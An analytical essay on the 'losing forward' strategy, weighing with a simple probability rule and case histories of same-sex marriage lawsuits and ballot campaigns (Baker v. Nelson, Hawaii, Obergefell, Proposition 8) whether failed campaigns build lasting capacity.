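# Losing forward: when failed campaigns build organizational and political capacity

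## What "losing forward" claims and how to test it

Losing forward means fighting a political campaign so that, even if it fails, the cause is in a better position for the next one. The phrase comes from the American movement for same-sex marriage, but the idea is common among people fighting against long odds. When told that an early, losing campaign will hurt their cause, advocates often reply that a losing campaign still trains people, builds lists and alliances, and leaves a record that others can use. That argument now matters to people who want AI safety laws, because California's governor vetoed a prominent AI safety bill in 2024 and two congressional candidates backed by donors worried about catastrophic risk have lost their races. Whether the argument is right depends partly on what defeats leave behind and partly on what we compare them with.

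### Wolfson's speech

Evan Wolfson, the lawyer who named the idea, was co-counsel in a historic Hawaii marriage case in the 1990s and by 2004 ran Freedom to Marry, a national campaign group. On 30 September 2004 he addressed a conference of gay and lesbian lawyers, in a speech later published as *Marriage Equality and Some Lessons for the Scary Work of Winning*. Massachusetts had begun to marry same-sex couples a few months earlier, and opponents had responded with ballot measures. Voters in Missouri and Louisiana had already passed theirs by wide margins, and more states were to vote in November. Wolfson told the lawyers to expect to lose many, perhaps all, of those votes, and his side went on to lose them all.

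Wolfson argued that where the movement could not win, it could still lose forward, "putting us in a better place for the inevitable next battle." Campaigners could enlist more supporters, build wider coalitions, and make it safer for candidates and other public figures to change position. Work in Georgia might get Bob Barr, a conservative former congressman, to publicly oppose a federal constitutional amendment on marriage. Work in Michigan might recruit union or corporate leaders even if the movement lost the vote there. He expected these gains to create a national climate in which some states would finish early and the others would be ready to follow.

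Wolfson qualified this promise in the same speech. His first lesson, ahead of losing forward, was that wins count for more than losses. Each state that let same-sex couples marry would show undecided Americans that families gained and nobody suffered, and he thought nothing else moved people as much. A defeat in Georgia was therefore useful because the movement had won in Massachusetts. He added that the strategy worked as long as the movement prevented a federal constitutional ban, which no later state victory could have undone.

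The other limit was a criticism of his own side. Most of that year's campaigns, Wolfson said, were "too little, too late." They had started too late to change minds and, on the advice of pollsters and political operatives, had avoided discussing the lives of actual couples, the subject on voters' minds. He divided the country roughly into a third in favor, a third firmly against and a third that campaigners could reach, and he thought the campaigns had given that last group too little to think about. Such a campaign ended up "not just not winning, but not even losing forward." In his account, the benefit depended on how people fought and did not follow automatically from defeat. When *The Advocate* printed half of the speech before the election, as Wolfson's *Marriage equality: Losing forward*, the introduction left out this condition and credited him with the view that the debate would have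 moved the country closer to equality even if every ban passed.

### What a defeat can leave behind

Capacity is whatever a cause can use in its next campaign. It has seven parts: trained people, lists of supporters and donors, money, relationships, policy expertise, a public record and knowledge of what works.

Organizers value trained people most. In 1988 Marshall Ganz, a veteran of the farm workers' union who now teaches organizing at Harvard, worked on a losing presidential campaign in California. According to Ganz's *Organizing Notes* (2018), 300 organizers recruited 11,000 precinct leaders, who put up 100,000 house signs and brought in 25,000 Election Day volunteers and 750,000 additional voters. Ganz reports that the effort gave the state a new wave of grassroots leaders for several years, but he was judging his own work and doesn't say how many stayed active. The same work also produces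 lists. In a model plan from the notes, five organizers each recruit 15 precinct leaders, each leader finds five phone-bank volunteers, and each volunteer secures 25 voters, so the campaign ends with the names of 9,375 people who have made some commitment. Another resource is money, such as the support that churches and foundations gave the civil rights movement.

One example of a relationship is the one Wolfson hoped to have with Bob Barr. Policy expertise is the skill of turning a demand into a statute. Activists in California needed it when they pressed for a broad partnership law the year after losing a vote on marriage. A public record includes testimony, court opinions and roll calls. Bill Moyer, an activist and trainer who had worked in the civil rights and anti-nuclear movements, gave an example in *The Movement Action Plan* (1987) when he wrote that it was better to have Congress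 vote on aid to the Nicaraguan contras than to let the CIA supply it in secret. Knowledge of what works can be very basic. Ganz expects volunteers to throw out their first script as soon as they have tried it on strangers, and he wants campaigns to have such small failures early, before they repeat a mistake at every door.

Much of this decays. People go back to their jobs, donors drift away, and lists of phone numbers go out of date. The part that matters for the next round is retained capacity, which is still usable when that round begins. A round is one attempt at a goal, such as a bill, a lawsuit or an election. Retention usually needs a vehicle, meaning an organization, official or network that carries people, lists and knowledge from one campaign to the next. Ganz makes this point by presenting organization as what comes after a campaign. He admits he once ran a campaign that peaked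 on its opening day. The leadership fell apart, and the people it had mobilized had nobody to follow.

Opponents also learn and recruit. Counter-mobilization is the money, organization and skill that they build in response to a campaign. In 2004 Wolfson thought his opponents had the advantage here, with a head start, more money and a network of megachurches. A defeat can also create an adverse precedent, meaning a ruling, law or constitutional amendment that makes later success harder. He believed that opponents were writing marriage bans into constitutions to bind a younger generation that they expected to disagree with them. An account of a lost campaign has to weigh both counter-mobilization and adverse precedent against whatever the losing side kept.

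### Better than what?

The claim that a defeat helped is incomplete without a comparison. The alternative could be a victory, staying out of the fight, or another use of the same people and money, and each comparison requires different evidence.

Losing nearly always looks worse than winning, and Wolfson never claimed otherwise. Comparing the two matters when a campaign chooses between an ambitious demand and a modest one that might pass, but it cannot settle whether a failed campaign should have taken place. People who list the harms of a defeat often compare it with victory, even though not campaigning would not have secured a victory either.

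Comparing a loss with not fighting requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the campaign. That estimate depends a good deal on who chose the fight. In 2004 opponents of same-sex marriage put the bans on the ballot, so the movement could only choose whether to campaign against them. The bans were going to pass either way, and a losing campaign could hardly make them worse. But a group that files its own lawsuit or sponsors its own ballot measure could have avoided the bad ruling or humiliating margin by waiting. Wolfson made his argument about fights that the other side had started, and applying it to voluntary ones requires further evidence.

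The last and most demanding comparison is with a smaller fight or another use of the money. Ten million dollars spent on a doomed campaign will train some volunteers, but it might have trained more in a city where the cause could win, or paid for ten years of policy staff. Supporters of a lost campaign rarely make this comparison, perhaps because there are endless alternatives to consider.

The California story that Wolfson told as proof fits none of these comparisons. In 2000 the state's voters passed the Knight Initiative, which defined marriage as between a man and a woman. He said polls showed support for same-sex marriage rising after the vote because the losing side had done some public education. The partnership law followed a year later, and then an "all but marriage" law due to take effect in January 2005. He thought marriage might come that year. It came in 2008, and voters took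 it away again within months. His story compares California before and after the defeat, but support might have grown anyway, for a reason Wolfson gave a minute later in the speech. He called death the movement's "secret weapon" because the young overwhelmingly favored same-sex marriage and were replacing people who did not. That change would have helped the movement even if it had sat out the 2000 vote.

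### A rule for deciding whether to fight

Three probabilities are enough to state the comparison with not fighting. Let w be the chance of winning now. Let p1 be the chance of winning later after a loss now, and p0 the chance of winning later without having fought now. A cause that fights can reach its goal by winning at once, with probability w, or by losing and then winning later, with probability (1 − w)p1. A cause that waits has only p0. Ignoring cost and delay, then, fighting is better when

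w + (1 − w)p1 > p0.

Suppose, for illustration, that w is 0.2 and p0 is 0.3. Rearranging the inequality gives p1 > (p0 − w)/(1 − w) = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so fighting is the better choice as long as a loss leaves the later chance of winning above one in eight. If a loss cuts that chance from 0.3 to 0.2, fighting still gives the cause a total chance of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, compared with 0.3 for waiting. The decision to fight can therefore be correct even if the defeat sets the cause back, because fighting also gives the cause a chance of winning outright.

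"The loss helped" is the stronger claim that p1 is greater than p0. Advocates on both sides confuse the two claims. A critic who shows that a defeat did damage has shown that p1 is below p0, but not that the fight was a mistake. A supporter can likewise show that the fight was a reasonable bet without showing that anything good came of losing it.

How much the difference matters depends on w. Keeping the invented p0 of 0.3, the later chance that a loss must leave intact changes as follows:

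| Chance of winning now (w) | Fighting pays if p1 is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 0.125 |
| 0.30 | 0 |

When the chance of winning now is at least as good as the chance from waiting, no amount of harm from a loss can make waiting better. A campaign with no chance at all is worth fighting only if the loss actually helps. This is awkward for losing forward because people mostly use the phrase when the odds are terrible. Wolfson introduced it for battles that "we cannot win," where w is near zero and the case for fighting depends entirely on the stronger claim that losing helps. An overconfident campaign that believes its chance is 0.2 when it is really 0.05 will also wrongly conclude that it should fight even if a loss would halve its later prospects.

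Cost and delay complicate the rule without changing its shape. Let d be the worth of a later win as a fraction of the worth of a win now, and let c be the cost of the present fight measured on the same scale. Leaving aside the cost of the later round, fighting is better when

w + (1 − w)d·p1 − c > d·p0.

If d is 0.8 and c is 0.05, both invented again, then with w at 0.2 and p0 at 0.3 the required p1 rises from 0.125 to about 0.14. Delay alone would lower the requirement to about 0.06, because only a cause that fights now can win now, while cost alone would raise it to about 0.19. If the fight has no chance of success, delay no longer favors fighting, and the required p1 is about 0.36, well above the 0.3 chance the cause would have had without fighting. To avoid counting costs twice, c should cover only what the fight takes from elsewhere, such as other causes or volunteers' private lives,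 because spending money that would otherwise have gone to the next round already lowers p1.

To compare the big campaign with a smaller fight, p0 is replaced by the chance of eventual success after the smaller fight. If a modest local campaign that costs the same would raise that chance from 0.3 to 0.4, the big campaign needs a p1 of 0.25 instead of 0.125, again ignoring cost and delay.

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, and p0 is the hardest to estimate because it describes a history that did not happen. Researchers can, however, examine the factors that affect them. They can check whether the same people, lists and donors turned up in the next round after a defeat, what vehicle brought them there, what opponents had built by then, and what law stood in the way. Evidence for p0 must come from trends that were under way before the fight, or from similar places where nobody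 fought. A defeat followed by a victory is weak evidence on its own, because people remember such pairs and forget the defeats that no victory followed (survivorship bias).

### What organizers teach about defeat

Organizers developed their views on losing through practice. Most of what they have written is teaching material, with many examples but few comparison groups. It is still the best guide to what p1 consists of.

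Ganz has the longest record, starting with the Freedom Summer of 1964 and including years with the farm workers and the design of the volunteer operation that helped elect Barack Obama in 2008. In Waging Nonviolence's interview *Veteran organizer Marshall Ganz sees a path to power under Trump* (2025), he said that winning cannot be a campaign's only purpose. He teaches that an effort should be judged by whether it advanced its goal, whether the organization came out stronger and whether the people in it grew. Ganz and Waxman (2023), in *People, Power and Change*, apply these criteria to teams. ACLU of Northern California's *Organizing*, a handbook that adapts his framework, applies them to single tactics. They extend easily to whole campaigns, as in Alliance for Justice's *Core Components of Community Organizing Evaluation* (2023), which holds that a group might lose a campaign and still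 count a win if it had built its power significantly.

The two extra tests could let every losing campaign claim to have passed something. Ganz seems aware of this risk. "Never pretend a loss is really a win," he tells students in *Organizing Notes*, because no one believes it and it devalues the work people put in. He says leaders should admit the loss, explain it, take responsibility, thank those who contributed and prepare for the next campaign. He also insists on numbers, and he and Waxman list volunteers recruited, money raised, meeting attendance and signed pledge cards among the measures a campaign should report as it goes. Setting such targets in advance makes excuses harder, because the campaign can fail to meet them. But these counts don't measure retention, since a volunteer counted in October may be gone by spring.

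Political scientist Hahrie Han's distinction between mobilizing and organizing bears most directly on who stays. Groups that mobilize try to get as many people as possible to take a particular action, such as signing a petition or coming to a rally. Groups that organize teach people to recruit and lead others. A group can do both, and Stepick's (2015) *How Organizations Develop Activists*, which introduces a series of essays on Han's 2014 book of the same name, discusses the promise and difficulty of combining them. The distinction matters after a loss because trained leaders can bring people back, while a campaign that only mobilized is left with a list of names. Leading Change Network's *The Practice of Social Movement Leadership*, an essay built on Ganz's methods, recalls the Egyptians who filled Tahrir Square to bring down Hosni Mubarak and then watched better-organized groups take power.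 The protesters had won their immediate demand, so the example also shows that a victory can leave a movement with little capacity.

This most often goes wrong in election campaigns, because they end on a fixed date and their staff have a strong reason to think only about that day. Ganz (2025) wrote that whether a campaign markets a candidate or builds an organization depends almost entirely on who happens to run its field program and on whether the campaign manager and the candidate understand the difference. If he is right, two campaigns with equal budgets and vote shares can leave behind very different amounts of organizational capacity, and the size of a defeat is a poor guide to how much the campaign built.

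Moyer's contribution concerns how defeat feels to activists. In the spring of 1977, police arrested 1,414 members of the Clamshell Alliance for occupying the site of a planned nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. They spent 12 days in jail, the story made news worldwide, and hundreds of similar groups formed. When Moyer met 45 Clamshell organizers the following February, he expected them to be proud and cheerful. Instead, they arrived dejected, convinced that two years of work had achieved nothing because construction at Seabrook was continuing. He stayed up most of the night drafting a model to persuade them otherwise.

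In the version that Moyer published, successful movements pass through eight stages. The fourth is the take-off, with dramatic protests and public opposition to existing policy rising from about 30 percent to 50 percent within a year or two. In the fifth, activists decide that they have failed because the policy has not changed, the crowds have shrunk and everyone is exhausted. But this stage runs at the same time as the sixth, in which the movement is winning over the majority. Moyer compared the despairing activists to parents who scold a daughter with perfect grades for not having graduated after two years of a four-year degree. People who think they have lost drop out or turn to tactics that repel the public, so a false belief that p1 is low can make it low.

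The model is comforting, so it needs a way to tell a movement that is quietly winning from one that is losing. Moyer called it only theoretical. Engler and Engler, in *Surviving the Ups and Downs of Social Movements*, warn against reading it as a guarantee and offer a test drawn from his work: pessimism is out of place if the movement has gained public sympathy, and warranted if its tactics are driving potential supporters away. The test is usable but generous, since public sympathy can rise for reasons unrelated to the campaign. It is similarly hard to tell what the Clamshell campaign achieved. New orders for reactors stopped, and both Moyer and the Englers give the movement much of the credit. Others pointed to cost overruns, high interest rates and the accident at Three Mile Island. Moyer dismissed these explanations as a refusal to acknowledge people power, but he offered no evidence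 that would separate the movement's effect from these other causes.

Saul Alinsky, the Chicago organizer who wrote *Rules for Radicals* (1971), by contrast advised organizers to begin with fights they can win. He compared a new organization to a young boxer, whose manager picks early opponents carefully because the wrong defeat can end a career. Ganz teaches something similar, despite his interest in what losers keep. *Organizing Notes* says that a good issue is "achievable, yet significant," and that a campaign grows like a snowball, as each small success persuades people that the next is possible. In the rule's terms, a new group's p1 may be close to zero after a heavy defeat, because the group may not survive to try again.

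Alinsky's advice assumes that the organizer can choose the fight, which the marriage movement could not do in 2004, so to that extent he and Wolfson were answering different questions. They conflict when a cause that can choose picks a long shot and counts on the lessons of losing. Choosing winnable fights also has a risk, as Alliance for Justice cautions, because a group can win repeatedly without changing anything for anyone. The Montgomery bus boycott, Ganz's standard example, avoided both dangers. Its leaders wanted to end segregation and chose to fight over seats on buses, a goal that nearly every Black resident of the city could advance by walking to work. They won after 381 days, by the count in the ACLU of Northern California's handbook. Ganz credits the boycott with producing a whole new generation of leaders, so in this case a winning campaign also built the people, skills and confidence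 that losing campaigns claim as consolation.

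## Lost marriage lawsuits, 1971 to 2015

Couples started the lawsuits over same-sex marriage, often against the advice of the movement's lawyers. These cases are a harder test of losing forward than the ballot votes in Wolfson's 2004 speech, because opponents had forced those votes on the movement. The earliest court defeat set a precedent that helped opponents of same-sex marriage for more than 40 years, though a defeat in 2014 helped the losing couples within months.

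### Baker v. Nelson

On 18 May 1970 two men at the University of Minnesota, Richard Baker and James Michael McConnell, applied for a marriage license in Minneapolis. The county clerk, Gerald Nelson, refused because they were both men, according to DocsTeach's *Supreme Court Order Baker v. Nelson*, and when they sued, a trial court ordered him not to issue the license. In October 1971 the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected their appeal in five pages, with no dissent. The couple appealed to the US Supreme Court, which on 10 October 1972 dismissed the case in one sentence, "for want of a substantial federal question." The justices had gathered no briefs and held no hearing, according to the National Constitution Center's *Constitution Check*.

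In 1972, federal law gave the couple a right of appeal to the Supreme Court because a state's highest court had upheld a state law against a challenge under the federal Constitution. The justices had to decide such appeals, and they disposed of many with one-line orders. An order like the one in Baker meant that they thought the constitutional claim too weak to need argument, so it counted as a ruling on the merits. In *Hicks v. Miranda* (1975), the Court told lower courts to follow these rulings unless later developments in its case law indicated otherwise. The rulings kept their force after Congress abolished most mandatory appeals in 1988. Today the Court can decline almost any case, and its refusal implies nothing about which side was right.

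Judges who disliked the result in Baker could find that later Supreme Court decisions had undermined it, or they could read it narrowly. In a same-sex couple's divorce case, for example, an appeals court noted that a summary dismissal like Baker reaches only the precise issues the parties had presented, in a passage reprinted by Metro Weekly. Judges who agreed with the result could cite it, as a Tennessee judge did in 2014 to uphold the state's refusal to recognize same-sex marriages from elsewhere, according to the ABA Journal's *Gay-marriage opponents cite SCOTUS summary dismissal in 1972*. Forty years after Baker, lawyers were also asking the Supreme Court to apply it to save a 1996 federal marriage law, SCOTUSblog reported.

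The movement gained very little from the lawsuits of the 1970s. In *"Love is Love" and Other Stories*, a 2020 interview, Wolfson said that the couples who brought them made the same arguments that won in 2015. Their briefs survived in the public record, but Wolfson made the case for marriage in a 1983 law school thesis, which a determined student could have written without the earlier defeats. In his account, the early couples lacked public support. Bailey, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Legal entrepreneurship and the evolution of multidimensional advocacy in social movements*, describe marriage as a marginal concern for the main gay rights organizations in the 1980s, so nobody was carrying people or skills from one marriage case to the next.

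Baker and McConnell do not deserve all the blame for the later damage. Other couples sued and lost in the same years, and if the two students had not sued, one of those cases might well have led to the same order.

### When a lost case can help

Several legal scholars have argued that some defeats in court are useful. Jules Lobel, a law professor and veteran of the Center for Constitutional Rights, guessed that he had lost 10 or 15 cases. In *Success Without Victory*, a Democracy Now! interview about his book of the same name, he cited the lawyers who challenged the fugitive slave laws before the Civil War. They lost repeatedly, but the arguments of one of them, Salmon Chase, became the basis of the Republican Party's platform. When prosecutors charged Susan B. Anthony with voting illegally in 1872, she used the case to reach hundreds of thousands of people. Lobel also saw value in a failed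 suit to stop U.S. Steel from closing its plants in Youngstown, Ohio, because it spurred fights against closures elsewhere.

By the time of the interview, Youngstown made no steel. Lobel defines success so loosely that it includes nearly any defeat other activists heard about, and he chose his examples knowing how they had turned out. The Chase example is stronger because it shows how the benefit arose. A new party needed a platform, and Chase had already written the arguments. In 1972, no party or large organization wanted what Baker and McConnell had written.

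*Winning Through Losing*, a 2011 article by Douglas NeJaime, another law professor, describes two uses of a loss in court. Inside a movement, leaders can use it to raise money, recruit, and present their organization as the one that stands up to hostile judges. Outside the movement, they can tell legislators and voters that the courts have failed and that somebody else must act. The article's main example is *Bowers v. Hardwick*, the 1986 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy. At least 21 state advocacy groups formed between that defeat and 2003, when the Court reversed itself in *Lawrence v. Texas*. Eleven states dropped their sodomy laws in the meantime, eight of them through their own courts. Unlike *Baker*, which had no dissent, *Bowers* had one by Justice John Paul Stevens, and the 2003 majority adopted his analysis in a passage quoted in the Constitutional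 Accountability Center's *Dissent and Vindication*.

Even Bowers harmed the movement. In 1987 a federal appeals court reasoned from it that if states could make gay sex a crime, judges could hardly object to other official discrimination against gay people. NeJaime (2025) cites that ruling as a warning in *Before Losing*. He wrote the essay partly to correct readers who thought he had said a movement wins whatever the judges decide. He had claimed only that a loss "may" help. He now argues that before suing, lawyers should ask how far a bad ruling would reach, whether officials outside the courts might counter it, and how the public would interpret it.

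On the second point he follows the legal scholar Catherine Albiston, who expected losses in court to be most useful when one party controls the courts and its rivals control the legislature. In 2009, after Democrats had taken control of Congress and the presidency, they reversed a Supreme Court decision on equal pay. But in 2025, when the Court upheld Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming care for minors, the state's leaders praised the ruling, and within days New Hampshire lawmakers gave final approval to their own bans.

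Baker fails on all three counts. The Supreme Court's order applied in every state. Most states still had sodomy laws in 1972, so their legislators were not going to help a gay couple who had lost in court, and most of the public would have thought the justices were obviously right.

Depoorter, in *The Upside of Losing* (2013), turned the same question into a decision about whether to sue. The usual advice is to bring the cases one is likely to win. Depoorter added that a plaintiff, or the group paying for the lawsuit, should weigh the political gain from a defeat against the cost of the bad precedent. He put this in words, but it is easy to write down. Let w be the chance of winning, V the value of a win, G the political gain from a loss, B the cost of the bad precedent and c the cost of the case. Suing is worthwhile when

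wV + (1 − w)(G − B) > c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100, c is 5 and w is 0.1. The case is then worth bringing even if a loss would do net harm, as long as the harm is less than about 5.6. If w is only 0.01, the case is worth bringing only if a loss would do net good of at least about 4. This matches the earlier rule that a hopeless fight is worth taking on only if losing it would help.

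Depoorter's example is *Kelo v. City of New London*. The Connecticut city wanted to take the homes of about 15 reluctant owners for a private redevelopment. In 2005 the Supreme Court allowed the takings, and people on the left and right were furious. Within five years, 43 states had changed their laws to restrict such takings. The Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that brought the case, had hoped to win but knew beforehand that it could use a loss politically. It also had little to lose in court, because earlier decisions favored the government.

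The count of states may overstate the gain. Depoorter cites the legal scholar Ilya Somin's finding that many of the new laws were weak or symbolic, and concedes that a victory might have served the owners better. Kelo still does well in the formula, with a large G and a small B. Baker had a small G and a large B. The Supreme Court had never ruled on same-sex marriage, so the couple's loss created an adverse precedent where none had existed. Few people were angry on their behalf, and Depoorter's mechanism depends on a public that dislikes the result.

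### Hawaii: a win that became a loss

In the next important case, three couples in Hawaii sued in 1991 with a local lawyer after national groups had declined to take them on. In May 1993, in *Baehr v. Lewin*, the state's supreme court held that refusing them marriage licenses appeared to be sex discrimination under the Hawaii constitution and sent the case back for the state to show a compelling reason. Wolfson joined as co-counsel. After a trial in 1996, a judge found that the state had no compelling reason but put the ruling on hold during the appeal. In November 1998, 69 percent of voters approved an amendment that let the legislature reserve marriage for opposite-sex couples. In 1999, before any same-sex couple had married, the state supreme court reversed the couples' victory, as William Eskridge, a historian of gay rights law, records.

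Congress had reacted before the trial judge ruled. The US Constitution requires states to give "full faith and credit" to each other's public acts and records, and lawmakers feared that couples would marry in Hawaii and demand recognition at home. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the Defense of Marriage Act cited the Hawaii litigation as the reason for the bill. The act allowed states to ignore same-sex marriages from other states and defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman for every federal purpose, including taxes, immigration and Social Security. The House passed it 342 to 67 and the Senate 85 to 14, and President Clinton signed it in September 1996. Dozens of states passed similar laws over the following years.

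Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist, and Michael Klarman, a legal historian, attributed this to lawyers getting ahead of the public. On their account, a court victory that most people oppose achieves little by itself but mobilizes opponents, who respond with laws that are harder to remove than the old ones. Rosenberg added that activists had mistaken winning in court for building a political movement, and that lawsuits used up the time and money a movement needs. In a passage that Bailey and colleagues quote, he concluded that the cause would have fared better if activists "had never brought litigation, or had lost their cases."

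Rosenberg objected to the victories, and he thought that losing would have done less harm. Events in Hawaii support his view of what caused the federal law, since Congress showed no interest in defining marriage for two decades after Baker and then did so three years after the couples' first win. The people who lost forward in Hawaii were the opponents of same-sex marriage, who lost in court in 1993 and 1996 and used those defeats to get a federal statute and a state constitutional amendment. NeJaime gives a similar example from California, where conservative Christian groups lost in the state supreme court in 2008 and took the question to the voters.

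In a 2012 talk, *Where Perry Fits in the National Strategy*, Wolfson rejected the idea of backlash. Quoting Martin Luther King, he argued that the hostility had been there all along, and he used to joke that "their backlash began before we even lashed." He was surely right about the hostility, but that doesn't explain why it led to a federal statute in 1996 and not in 1986.

*Lawyering for Marriage Equality* (Cummings and NeJaime, 2010) and work by Thomas Keck and others showed that movement lawyers never relied on courts alone. In California, they generally avoided filing marriage suits and worked through the legislature and public education, using litigation mainly to defend the laws they had won. Bailey and colleagues report fairly strong agreement among scholars on this point. This evidence refutes the charge that the lawyers were naive, but careful lawyers can also provoke a backlash.

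Keck also argued in a 2009 article, *Beyond Backlash*, that the critics had exaggerated the harm and overlooked what the lawsuits had won. Events in Hawaii partly support this view. The legislature that put the amendment on the ballot in 1997 also created a new status for couples who could not marry, with rights such as inheritance and hospital visits. By Wolfson's figures, public support for same-sex marriage doubled from 27 percent in 1996 to 54 percent in 2012. But Depoorter cites survey research that found a backlash after two court victories in 2003, so support most likely dipped temporarily during a longer rise. These polls cannot show whether support would have risen faster without the lawsuits.

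The movement's gains from the Hawaii case are much easier to trace than any from Baker. Wolfson credited Hawaii with starting the national strategy and making Americans take the subject seriously, so that two-thirds of them expected gay people to win the right to marry. He was judging his own work, but the later work of the people and organizations involved can be traced. While the Hawaii case was still going on, lawyers opened what he called a "second front" in Vermont, which led to a ruling in 1999 and the country's first civil unions in 2000. One of the Vermont lawyers, Mary Bonauto of Gay & Lesbian Advocates & Defenders (GLAD), then led the case in Massachusetts. After 2001 Wolfson set up Freedom to Marry, which coordinated the campaigns. The movement now had organizations that carried experience from one state to the next.

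The federal law took little away from same-sex couples before 2004, because no American state had yet married any. From then until 2013, its definition of marriage denied federal benefits to same-sex couples who had legally married. That was a serious harm, although without the work that began in Hawaii, there might have been no married same-sex couples in Massachusetts for the law to affect.

### Massachusetts and the art of avoiding a bad precedent

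GLAD filed *Goodridge v. Department of Public Health* in 2001, in state court and under the Massachusetts constitution alone. *Baker* did not bind the court, because it concerned the federal Constitution, and the US Supreme Court could not review the result. The state's highest court ruled for the couples in November 2003, and the first licenses followed on 17 May 2004. A win was also safer in Massachusetts than in Hawaii, because two successive legislatures had to approve a constitutional amendment before it could go to the voters. By the time opponents had secured the first approval, many legislators had seen their constituents marry. The last serious attempt at an amendment failed in 2007. Opponents had more success in other states, where they put marriage bans on the ballot.

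Suing only in state courts avoided Baker, but the movement had to win one state at a time, and couples in hostile states had no recourse. For years, NeJaime writes, movement lawyers avoided federal challenges to state marriage bans and tried to talk others out of bringing them. He draws on interviews by the legal scholar Gwendolyn Leachman, whose subjects remembered how opponents had used earlier defeats on marriage against gay parents and unmarried partners. When these lawyers did go to federal court, they sought federal recognition of marriages that a state had already allowed. A win in these cases would have had limited reach, but the lawyers could lose without affecting the state bans.

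Movement lawyers could not control who sued. In 2009 two famous private lawyers, Ted Olson and David Boies, challenged California's marriage ban in federal court and sought a nationwide ruling. Movement lawyers failed to stop the case, known as Perry, so they tried to join it, argued for a full trial and later proposed that the appeals court decide a narrow question affecting only a handful of states. Lawyers from private firms tended to worry less about losing. One who had worked on a marriage case told Leachman that everyone on the team expected to win, and doubted that people had thought deeply about what a loss would mean. This kind of overconfidence can make a lawsuit that isn't worth the risk pass the earlier rule for deciding whether to fight.

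The Supreme Court decided *Perry* on procedural grounds in 2013, which restored same-sex marriage in California but left other states' bans in place. On the same day, in *United States v. Windsor*, it struck down the federal definition of marriage. The movement's cautious cases had produced the more useful precedent, and couples nationwide began to cite *Windsor* against state bans.

### The Sixth Circuit and Obergefell

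By October 2014 four federal appeals courts had ruled for same-sex couples, concluding that later decisions meant Baker was no longer binding. The Supreme Court declined to review the first three of these rulings, and same-sex marriages began in more states. But on 6 November the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to uphold the bans on same-sex marriage in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Supreme Court's 1972 order in Baker still bound his court, because only the Supreme Court could overrule its own decisions and it had not overruled this one. In his view, Windsor did not change that, since it concerned a federal law that interfered with states' own definitions of marriage. He also rejected each of the couples' other constitutional arguments and said that voters should settle the question. He would probably have reached the same result without Baker.

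This defeat was useful almost immediately. The Supreme Court is much more likely to take a case when appeals courts disagree, and until then they had mostly agreed. The losing couples' lawyers made the new split their first argument in the ACLU's *Joint Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The Kentucky couples listed disagreement over Baker itself among their reasons for review in their *Petition for Writ Love v Beshear*. James Obergefell of Ohio was among those who had lost, as the caption of the Sixth Circuit's *DeBoer v. Snyder* shows. The Court took the cases in January 2015, and on 26 June it held in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, by five votes to four, that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. It also ended the old precedent, writing that "Baker v. Nelson must be and now is overruled," as excerpted in The American Yawp's *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015).

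In Depoorter's terms, the Sixth Circuit case had a small B, because the four states already banned same-sex marriage and other appeals courts had rejected the reasoning that Sutton accepted. Its G was large, but the gain came from a higher court, not public anger. The gain also depended on victories elsewhere, because the 2014 loss created a conflict among the courts only after other couples had won. When Baker lost in 1972, there were no such wins for the ruling to conflict with.

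If the couples in the Sixth Circuit had won, they would probably have married sooner, instead of waiting almost eight months. But couples in the remaining states might have waited longer, since the Supreme Court would have had less reason to step in until another appeals court upheld a ban. The defeat therefore seems to have brought a national ruling forward, with a modest delay for the couples who lost. By then, public support had reached 63 percent, according to Wolfson's figures, and the movement had spent two decades building it.

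## Lost marriage votes in California and Maine

Between 2004 and 2008, while the movement's lawyers worked through the state courts, opponents of same-sex marriage put constitutional bans before voters 27 times and won 26 times. All 13 states that voted in 2004 approved their bans, as Wolfson had warned they might. The exception was Arizona in 2006, where voters narrowly rejected a ban that also threatened benefits for unmarried straight couples. The campaign against it talked mostly about those couples. Two years later, Arizona voters approved a ban covering only marriage, with 56 percent in favor.

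Wolfson had also predicted that these votes could leave the movement in a better position, and the record is mixed. According to Freedom to Marry's history of the campaign, Bob Barr, whom Wolfson had hoped to recruit in Georgia, later turned against the federal marriage law he had helped draft and endorsed same-sex marriage. The losing campaign in Georgia may have had nothing to do with that change. The donor Tim Gill responded to the 2004 bans by founding the Gill Action Fund, which later helped win same-sex marriage in New York. In 2005 more than a dozen leaders drew up a long-term plan that every major gay rights group signed, but the defeats had also led some of those groups to suggest slowing down. None of the 26 states voted to remove its ban before the courts overturned it, and the last bans stood until the Supreme Court's ruling in 2015.

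### Proposition 8

California's vote was especially painful because thousands of same-sex couples had married there since a court victory in May 2008. That November, voters approved Proposition 8, which banned such marriages again, by 52 percent to 48. About 13.7 million people voted in the election, and the margin was about 600,000 votes, according to Keen News Service's *Prop 8 loss* (2010). Together the two sides spent more than $80 million. The ban's opponents spent slightly more than its supporters, so lack of money alone does not explain their loss.

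David Fleischer, an organizer who had fought many such measures, obtained the losing campaign's private polls and published them in August 2010 with a long analysis. Six weeks before the election, the race was too close to call. More than 687,000 voters then came to support the ban, he wrote in *Behind the numbers of Prop. 8* (Los Angeles Times, 2010), and over 500,000 of them had children under 18 at home. Many were white Democrats. After the election, a misleading exit poll had led people to blame Black voters. Most Black voters did oppose same-sex marriage, but few changed their minds during the campaign.

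Fleischer attributed the shift to television. In the most-shown ad for the ban, a girl comes home and tells her mother she learned in school that she could marry another girl when she grew up. Californians saw the Yes campaign's ads 20 to 40 times each, depending on where they lived. The No campaign took about two weeks to respond directly, according to the blogger Jim Burroway (Burroway (2010), in *Prop 8 Report*). Fleischer thought the response worked but was "too little, too late," the same words Wolfson had used about the 2004 campaigns. The No campaign also recruited 51,000 volunteers, then had them build a list of supporters who were mostly going to vote anyway.

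In 2008, after two dozen defeats, pollsters advised the No campaign to avoid talking about actual couples, because vague arguments tested better than ones that mentioned gay people. Wolfson had criticized the same advice in 2004. The campaign's leaders resisted at first, but its later ads mostly avoided the subject. Fleischer found that only two of the campaign's television ads had a measurable effect on voters, and they were the only two that used the word "gay."

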